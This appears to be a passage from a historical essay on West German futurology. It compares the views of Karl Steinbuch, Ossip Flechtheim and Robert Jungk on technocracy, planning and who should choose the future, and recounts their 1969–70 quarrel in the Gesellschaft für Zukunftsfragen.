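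The control loop shows what he probably had in mind. Suppose that citizens want to swim in a polluted river again. They set a target for water quality, and officials measure how far the river falls short of it. Computers calculate how much sewage plants, limits on factory discharges or other measures would help. The government chooses a measure, officials take new readings, and the government makes corrections until the river reaches the target. Machines and experts do most of the work in this example, but the citizens set the target.

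Steinbuch wanted such steering to bring runaway technical progress under control. He called for more planning and for early-warning systems in which far-sighted scientists would point out the dangers and opportunities of coming developments. These scientists would act as the control loop's sensors, reporting problems while there was still time to correct course.

In 1968 Steinbuch also called for "concrete, criticisable social utopias" that would describe how people might live with future technology in one, two or three generations. He wanted people to play through possible futures in public and examine what each would require and lead to. This was a good proposal, because it would give voters alternatives to choose between, such as two detailed pictures of how a city might use faster computers, rather than just a forecast that computers would get faster. In the same context, however, he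 insisted that such designs had to be "sober, quantifying analyses", which most citizens could not produce.

It is unclear from the surviving quotations who would appoint the far-sighted scientists, or what a government would have to do when it received a warning. Parliaments later adopted a more modest solution by setting up offices designed to advise elected politicians on the likely effects of new technology and leave the decisions to them. The United States Congress set up its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and the Bundestag has had a similar office since 1990.

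### Was Steinbuch a technocrat?

Steinbuch described his state as he did partly to distinguish it from the "technical state" of the sociologist Helmut Schelsky, who had started the West German debate on technocracy in 1961. Schelsky argued that people in modern societies live in a world they have made by technical means, and that each technical solution creates new problems that call for further technical solutions. In his view, each of these problems has one best method at a given state of knowledge, and as experts get better at finding it, politicians have less to decide. Elections and parliaments can continue, but the will of the people loses its importance because the requirements of each problem determine what the government does.

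Schelsky's argument is weak where it assumes that there is one best method. The best road between two towns may be the cheapest, the fastest or the one that spares a wood, and an engineer cannot say which until somebody has chosen among these aims. Steinbuch's insistence that human beings set the goals is therefore a proper answer to Schelsky. It also explains why he distrusted talk of Sachzwänge, since a constraint usually determines a government's decision only if the government keeps its existing goal.

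The philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a further criticism in the 1960s. He distinguished technical questions, about how to achieve a given end, from practical ones, about how people want to live together. Science answers technical questions by giving people control over things and processes. When a government treats practical questions as technical ones, it still exercises power, but citizens can no longer recognise its decisions as political and so cannot argue about them.

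Habermas thought politicians should not simply choose the ends and leave the means to experts, because ends and means affect each other. People may give up a goal when they learn what it would involve, and a new technique can give them new wishes. He wanted scientists and politicians to discuss means and ends together, in front of a public that could join in. This is a problem for the cybernetic state, which seems to need a target before it can start. Steinbuch's public trials of possible futures would have helped, since citizens could have changed their goals after seeing the consequences.

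His definition of rationality was a bigger obstacle. If thought is rational only when a computer can reproduce it, then the choice of goals either lies outside reason or could in principle be made by a computer. In the first case, the perfectly rational machinery serves whatever wishes happen to prevail. In the second, the human helmsman is unnecessary. Steinbuch could have avoided this dilemma by relying on critical judgement to choose goals, but he would then have had to accept that this kind of reason works by argument between citizens and may never produce a single correct answer.

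His statements about who should take part are inconsistent. In *Falsch programmiert* he wrote that decisions about the way ahead could not be "the privilege of a few", because everyone who suffers from wrong decisions has a right to help make them. This democratic principle directly contradicts technocracy. Yet in the preface to a conference volume of 1970 he wrote that expertise "must precede criticism". In October 1970, according to Archivportal-D, he wrote a paper for a white-collar union on the technical intelligentsia as a political force. Engineers have as much right to political influence as anyone else, but if people must acquire expertise before they may criticise, most of those affected by a decision will not be allowed to criticise it.

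Critics soon called Steinbuch a technocrat. Heyder had praised him in 1968, but in 1970, after Steinbuch's public quarrel with younger critics in 1969, Heyder wrote that he had become an advocate of a rather conservative futurology that used technocratic elites to stabilise existing power. The label has lasted. In *Geschichte der Zukunft*, the historian Joachim Radkau's chapter on West German alarms about education has a heading on the "outbursts of rage of the technocrat Karl Steinbuch".

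The charge is unfair to Steinbuch's stated aims, since he rejected rule by technical necessity and said everyone should have a say. It is a fairer criticism of the arrangements he proposed, which gave scientists definite tasks, such as running the warning systems and advising on values, but gave citizens only a general right to take part. He also did not explain how a society should choose its goals when its members want different things.

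## Who should choose the future: Steinbuch, Flechtheim and Jungk

Flechtheim and Jungk thought that choosing goals was the most important part of research on the future, and that engineers should not choose them alone. In the winter of 1969–70 their disagreement with Steinbuch became a public quarrel. It ended with Jungk resigning from the Gesellschaft für Zukunftsfragen, the West German association for research on the future, and Steinbuch gradually withdrawing from the field.

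### Flechtheim's futurology

Flechtheim came to the subject as a disappointed Marxist. He joined the Communist Party as a student in 1927, attracted by the idea that anyone who strictly applied Marx's economic laws could predict history as well as explain it. Three months in the Soviet Union in 1931 sobered him, and he left the party around the time the Nazis took power. In 1939, in exile, he wrote that Marx had oversimplified history by treating it as necessary progress, a view that could not account for the force of ideology in the Russian Revolution or National Socialism. The Nazis' policy of extermination and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki destroyed his remaining faith in progress.

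Flechtheim still believed that scholars could study where history was heading, and in 1945 he proposed futurology as the science for doing so. He thought the world might move towards freedom, equality and justice, or civilisation might collapse in new wars, but he considered a third course most likely, in which revolutions and compromises would slowly lead to a peaceful world state. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast of September 1945 that the United States and the Soviet Union would fight a nuclear war in the second half of the 1950s.

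Flechtheim sent his essay to many American college deans, hoping for a teaching post, but they showed little interest. His *Futurology* (1972), an essay that the American writer Alvin Toffler included in an anthology, defends the subject by arguing that forecasting would matter even if it only revealed the inevitable. People who know a flood is coming can move to higher ground even though they cannot stop it.

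He returned to futurology in 1963–64, after meeting Jungk, and in 1967 he divided it into three parts:

1. **Forecasting** asks, for example, how fast industry and population will grow and when raw materials will run out.
2. **Planning** covers the ways in which governments in East and West draw up programmes, from binding plans to mere guidelines.
3. **The philosophy of the future** deals with method, the theory of knowledge and ethics.

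He said little about planning or forecasting, but in 1963 he noted that once new factors affect a process, a forecaster can predict it only if those factors are few and he knows their effects from similar cases. Steinbuch's argument that technical change is steady does not include this condition.

Flechtheim was mainly interested in the philosophy. He took its central distinction from the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who contrasted ideology with utopia in 1929. For Mannheim, both go beyond existing reality, but only utopia succeeds in changing it. Flechtheim gave the words a more political sense, using "ideology" for the justification of the existing order and "utopia" for a radical break with it. He counted conservatism as ideology, along with the claim of Daniel Bell and other liberals that the age of ideologies was over. Futurology would share utopia's criticism of the present but would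 not promise a paradise.

He also wanted it to open a "third way" between capitalism and communism, which he called a dynamic and democratic humanism. In 1967 he hoped for a "third front" of like-minded people in both blocs who would bring East and West closer. He placed much of this hope in the reform communists of Czechoslovakia, whom Soviet troops crushed in August 1968.

Critics objected that Flechtheim was presenting a political programme as a science. The name "futurology" also suggested that its practitioners could predict the future with certainty, an impression de Jouvenel had been careful to avoid. Flechtheim replied that futurologists must never falsify or overlook anything when they say what is probable, but that where several futures are possible, they may and even should argue for what ought to happen. He thought public criticism, more than the neutrality of each researcher,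 made science objective.

This answer is good but incomplete. A doctor can give an honest estimate of a smoker's life expectancy and still urge him to stop. But a futurologist also has to judge which futures are possible, and his hopes can easily influence that judgement, as Flechtheim's perhaps did about Czechoslovakia. Flechtheim's definition of ideology is also a problem, because it makes anyone who defends the existing order an ideologist, however good his evidence. Steinbuch dismissed his opponents in much the same way.

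### Jungk's open futures

Jungk came to the subject through reporting. For his 1952 bestseller, *Die Zukunft hat schon begonnen* ("The Future Has Already Begun"), he visited American weapons laboratories, factories and think tanks, and concluded that Americans were trying to conquer the future as they had once conquered land. He later recalled a leukaemia patient in Hiroshima who told him that protesters against the bomb "always begin too late". He took this to mean that people had to think about dangers before they arose.

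In the early 1960s he called for "social imagination". He thought the Nazis' visions of a thousand-year empire had frightened the cleverest Germans away from visions, and that social scientists had discouraged them further by showing how complicated societies are. He argued that designing a better society was still necessary and could never be free of values. From about 1964 he spoke of a modest science of the future, whose practitioners would say only "it could be like this" and then tell members of the public that they could still intervene. He admitted that such knowledge was usually incomplete and often wrong.

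Jungk distinguished three kinds of forecasting. Intuitive forecasting uses the hunches of gifted individuals or, as in the Delphi method, of panels of experts. Exploratory forecasting extends present developments or models a system on a computer. In normative forecasting, which he considered the most important, the researcher sets a goal and works back from it to the present. If a city wants to be free of cars in twenty years, its planners ask what trams it would need by then, when construction would have to begin, and what the council must decide this year. Exploratory forecasters would start with the number of cars and might conclude that the city needs more roads.

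His own example was the American Moon landing, in which engineers had "made" the future by working towards a goal. It is an awkward example for a supporter of democracy, since President Kennedy had set the goal and ordinary Americans had little part in it. Jungk warned that normative forecasting could lead to a technocratic or "neo-totalitarian" system if politicians alone chose the goals. He wanted a forum of advisers to discuss possible goals and compare them with what the population wanted.

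In the late 1960s Jungk and his colleague Norbert Müllert developed the futures workshop (Zukunftswerkstatt), in which ordinary people plan for the future themselves. Participants first list their complaints about a problem. They then invent solutions without considering money or regulations, and finally work out which of them they could carry out and how. Tenants on a housing estate might complain that their children have nowhere to play, imagine the whole car park as a garden, and end by asking the council to close half of it. The method became widely used only in the 1970s, as citizens' initiatives grew.

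Greite (2007), in *Robert Jungk. Der Wissensvermittler*, calls Jungk a pioneer of a "left" futurology that defended individual responsibility against planning by the state and technocrats. This description fits the workshop better than his writings of the mid-1960s, when he wanted to train millions of people as planners so that they could join in the debate. He also borrowed from Mannheim the idea that society should systematically form "the best human types". Seefried objects that this is itself technocratic, because Jungk did not say who would educate the planners or how much freedom they would keep. The objection is fair, because although teaching people to read a budget helps them take part, forming a new type of human being requires somebody to decide beforehand what that type should be.

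Jungk also thought that a futures researcher must sometimes speak for the unborn against the citizens of today. Future people cannot vote, so they do lack representation. But they also cannot correct the researcher who speaks for them, which gives the researcher an authority much like that of Steinbuch's far-sighted scientists.

### Where the three men differed

| | Steinbuch | Flechtheim | Jungk |
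|---|---|---|---|
| What is knowledge of the future? | Certain or probable statements that researchers reach by tested procedures | Hypotheses like those of the social sciences, and a philosophy | Incomplete knowledge of many possible futures |
| Do values belong in the research? | Originally no; from 1968 he also called for desirable futures | Yes, but forecasts must stay objective | Yes, the work starts from a goal |
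| Who takes part? | Mostly experts, although everyone affected has a right to help decide | Scholars from many fields, under public criticism | Experts and the public together |
| What is planning for? | Using technical progress and controlling it | A peaceful, democratic socialist world | Letting people shape a more humane future |

The three men also had much in common. All believed that change was accelerating and that society had to plan. Jungk said in 1962 that Western societies were racing into the dark without headlights, an image much like Steinbuch's driverless vehicle. Jungk liked the Delphi method and wanted planners to learn cybernetics. As late as 1968 he took scenarios from Herman Kahn without questioning how Kahn had arrived at them.

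In the same year Steinbuch moved towards the other two, and his socialism was not far from Flechtheim's. His call in *Falsch programmiert* for utopias that could be criticised raised the question of how people should live, which extrapolation could not answer. He also wanted intellectual experiments instead of conformity. On the book's last page, which Heyder quotes, he warned that a society unable to discuss necessary changes was preparing for violent ones.

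Steinbuch and Jungk still disagreed about the order of the work. Steinbuch wanted the facts and figures before the public discussion, whereas Jungk wanted people to say what they hoped for first, and experts then to look for ways to achieve it. Starting with experts lets them decide which possibilities the public hears about, but starting with the public risks wasting much effort before an aim proves impossible. A sensible planner would go back and forth between the two, and neither man's writings of 1968 ruled this out, so their quarrel needs further explanation.

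### The quarrel in the Gesellschaft für Zukunftsfragen

The Gesellschaft für Zukunftsfragen, founded in Duisburg on 8 December 1967, brought together scientists, journalists, trade unionists and industrialists. Its first chairman was Werner Holste, an engineer who sat on the board of a machine-building company and soon afterwards became head of research at Volkswagen. Volkswagen promised the society a large donation. Steinbuch and Flechtheim sat on the first board, and Jungk belonged to a wider action committee. Early in 1968 Jungk and Steinbuch were planning a journal together, to be called "Zukünfte" ("Futures"), but the publisher withdrew.

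That spring Steinbuch asked Jungk to review *Falsch programmiert* for the weekly *Die Zeit*. Jungk refused in a fairly friendly letter. He supported the demands in the last chapter but thought they contradicted the rest of the book. He found its picture of man so narrow and "one-dimensional" that such a man could never design a more humane society. He asked the newspaper to find a reviewer who could praise the book, but Steinbuch was still deeply hurt.

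The next dispute was about money. In April 1969 the federal research minister announced an industrial institute for futures research in Hanover. Holste had been preparing it with support from Volkswagen, Siemens and other companies, but most of the action committee learned of it only shortly before the announcement or afterwards. Jungk accused the board of "semi-totalitarian methods", and Flechtheim feared that industry, bureaucrats and technocrats would take over the whole field. Holste announced his resignation in July, and Volkswagen held back its next donation.

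Jungk exaggerated, but he had reason to worry about who would use the results. Companies paid for most of the institute's work, which dealt with materials, transport and foreign markets. However, the institute published its general studies rather than keeping them secret. Its members therefore gained no advantage over their competitors, which was one reason they lost interest. The institute closed at the end of 1973.

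### "Systems 69"

The conflict became public in November 1969 at "Systems 69", an international symposium on the Munich trade-fair grounds. Steinbuch organised it for the society and the Berlin Centre for Futures Research, and later edited the proceedings. About 750 industry representatives attended, along with 250 scientists, some fifty officials and a few politicians. Companies exhibited video telephones and other new equipment, but the microphones and slide projectors kept breaking down. Steinbuch wanted to inform those responsible for planning about "foreseeable technical progress", and he repeated his forecasts of learning machines, programmed teaching and information banks.

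The programme was less one-sided than its critics claimed. Holste and a transport expert proposed analysing the present traffic system and extrapolating from it, and mentioned noise and air pollution only in passing. But the systems researchers Helmut Krauch and Horst Rittel argued that citizens should help set the goals of town planning and research policy.

In a panel discussion, Jungk said that researchers should stop extending the present and invent new futures, which required "radical criticism" of existing society. Students and doctoral candidates from Berlin, where he taught, supported him. He had obtained a Volkswagen Foundation grant for their travel. Hecklers called the conference "wrongly programmed", borrowing the title of Steinbuch's bestseller. The students complained that an elite was presenting its idea of the future as the only possible one, and they wanted to discuss what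 technical progress would do to society. Steinbuch answered that other events would deal with this, and that his systems analysis did include social "boundary conditions".

After Jungk left, Steinbuch had one of the students' microphones switched off. Part of the audience then sided with the students. About eighty people met in a hall of the congress centre and a nearby beer cellar, where they wrote leaflets and questions for the speakers. They asked one speaker whether data banks might allow some people to rule others by controlling information, and whether data-processing specialists should swear a Hippocratic oath.

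Steinbuch argued that people must understand the technology before they discuss its social and political consequences. He was partly right, since someone who does not know what a data bank can store will fear the wrong things. But the students' question required very little technical knowledge, because a citizen can ask who may read his tax file without knowing how the computer finds it. The students had identified a danger that Steinbuch's forecast of information banks left out. He had himself asked for this kind of public criticism a year earlier.

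### "Amputation"

Steinbuch blamed Jungk and the students for the bad press that followed, and accused them of "primitive machine-breaking". He refused to work with Jungk any longer and pressed for his expulsion from the society, which he called an "amputation". He published an appeal in the newspaper *Die Welt* to save futurology from the neo-Marxists. In it he accused his opponents of a "wish-list futurology" that ignored what was feasible, and compared them to the Nazis. He placed himself among the "technocrats", and said that enlightened scientists preferred to speak of statements not yet refuted rather than of truth. This was Popper's position, which Steinbuch had called only half right in 1966.

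Jungk was moving in the opposite direction. Early in 1970 he wrote to the television journalist Rüdiger Proske, an old friend and co-founder of the society, that economic interest groups and an overgrown bureaucracy ruled West Germany. He wanted a "humane socialism" and spoke of revolution, though he rejected violence and a dictatorship of the proletariat. Proske, a Social Democrat, replied that he saw in this a liberalised communism under the banner of humanism, and broke with him.

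At the society's meeting in February 1970, the board gave in to Steinbuch and proposed, over Flechtheim's objection, that members not re-elect Jungk to the action committee. Jungk accepted this, and Steinbuch was ready to step down as well. But during a break Jungk took a letter by Steinbuch from a colleague's papers and gave it to the press, which made the word "amputation" public. Jungk resigned in March in protest against futures research that power elites controlled and shielded from laymen.

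Both men behaved badly, and by this stage they were arguing more about capitalism and Marxism than about forecasting. Seefried connects the bitterness with their experience of the Nazi period, which had left people on both sides afraid that the past might return. The student movement and the dispute over money from industry added to the bitterness.

Eberspächer (2017), in *Robert Jungk*, holds Jungk partly responsible for the lack of a broadly established science of the future in the German-speaking countries. The society lost its best-known members over the quarrel, but this does not seem to have deterred others, since membership grew from about forty in March 1969 to over 180 by the end of 1971. Flechtheim and Jungk also remained active in the field. According to IZT's *Zukunftsforschung* (2022), both served for many years among the honorary directors, board members and advisers of the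 IZT, an institute for futures studies and technology assessment. Steinbuch rarely came to the society's meetings after that and gradually gave up futures research, although *Programm 2000* and his television series both came after the quarrel began.

### "Kurskorrektur"

In the following years Steinbuch moved from the Social Democrats towards the CSU, the conservative party that governed Bavaria. In 1973 he published *Kurskorrektur* ("Course Correction"), a short book that reached a second edition that year. He had left Deutsche Verlags-Anstalt for Seewald, a Stuttgart publisher that had also published the CSU's chairman, Franz Josef Strauß. One library catalogue files the book under domestic politics. The titles of his later books were openly partisan. The encyclopaedia entry *Karl Steinbuch* lists one from 1984 on "our manipulated democracy", whose subtitle asks whether Germans must live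 with "the leftist lie".

Historians disagree about how much Steinbuch had changed. Anton Guhl's 2020 article in *Technikgeschichte* is about the "course corrections of a technocrat", and its subtitle dates his turn to the right to after 1970. Seefried thinks that Steinbuch's values had been conservative all along, and that when he talked of participation in 1968 and 1969 he was largely trying to please the reformers.

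Some evidence supports her view, since even in his reforming phase Steinbuch trusted experts more than the public and described critical thinking as conservative. But she has to discount the socialism of *Falsch programmiert*, which few conservatives would have professed even to win over Social Democrats. Guhl's word "turn" fits his economic policy better, though the *Welt* appeal suggests that the turn began with the quarrel over "Systems 69". Steinbuch's view of who should speak first about the future changed much less.
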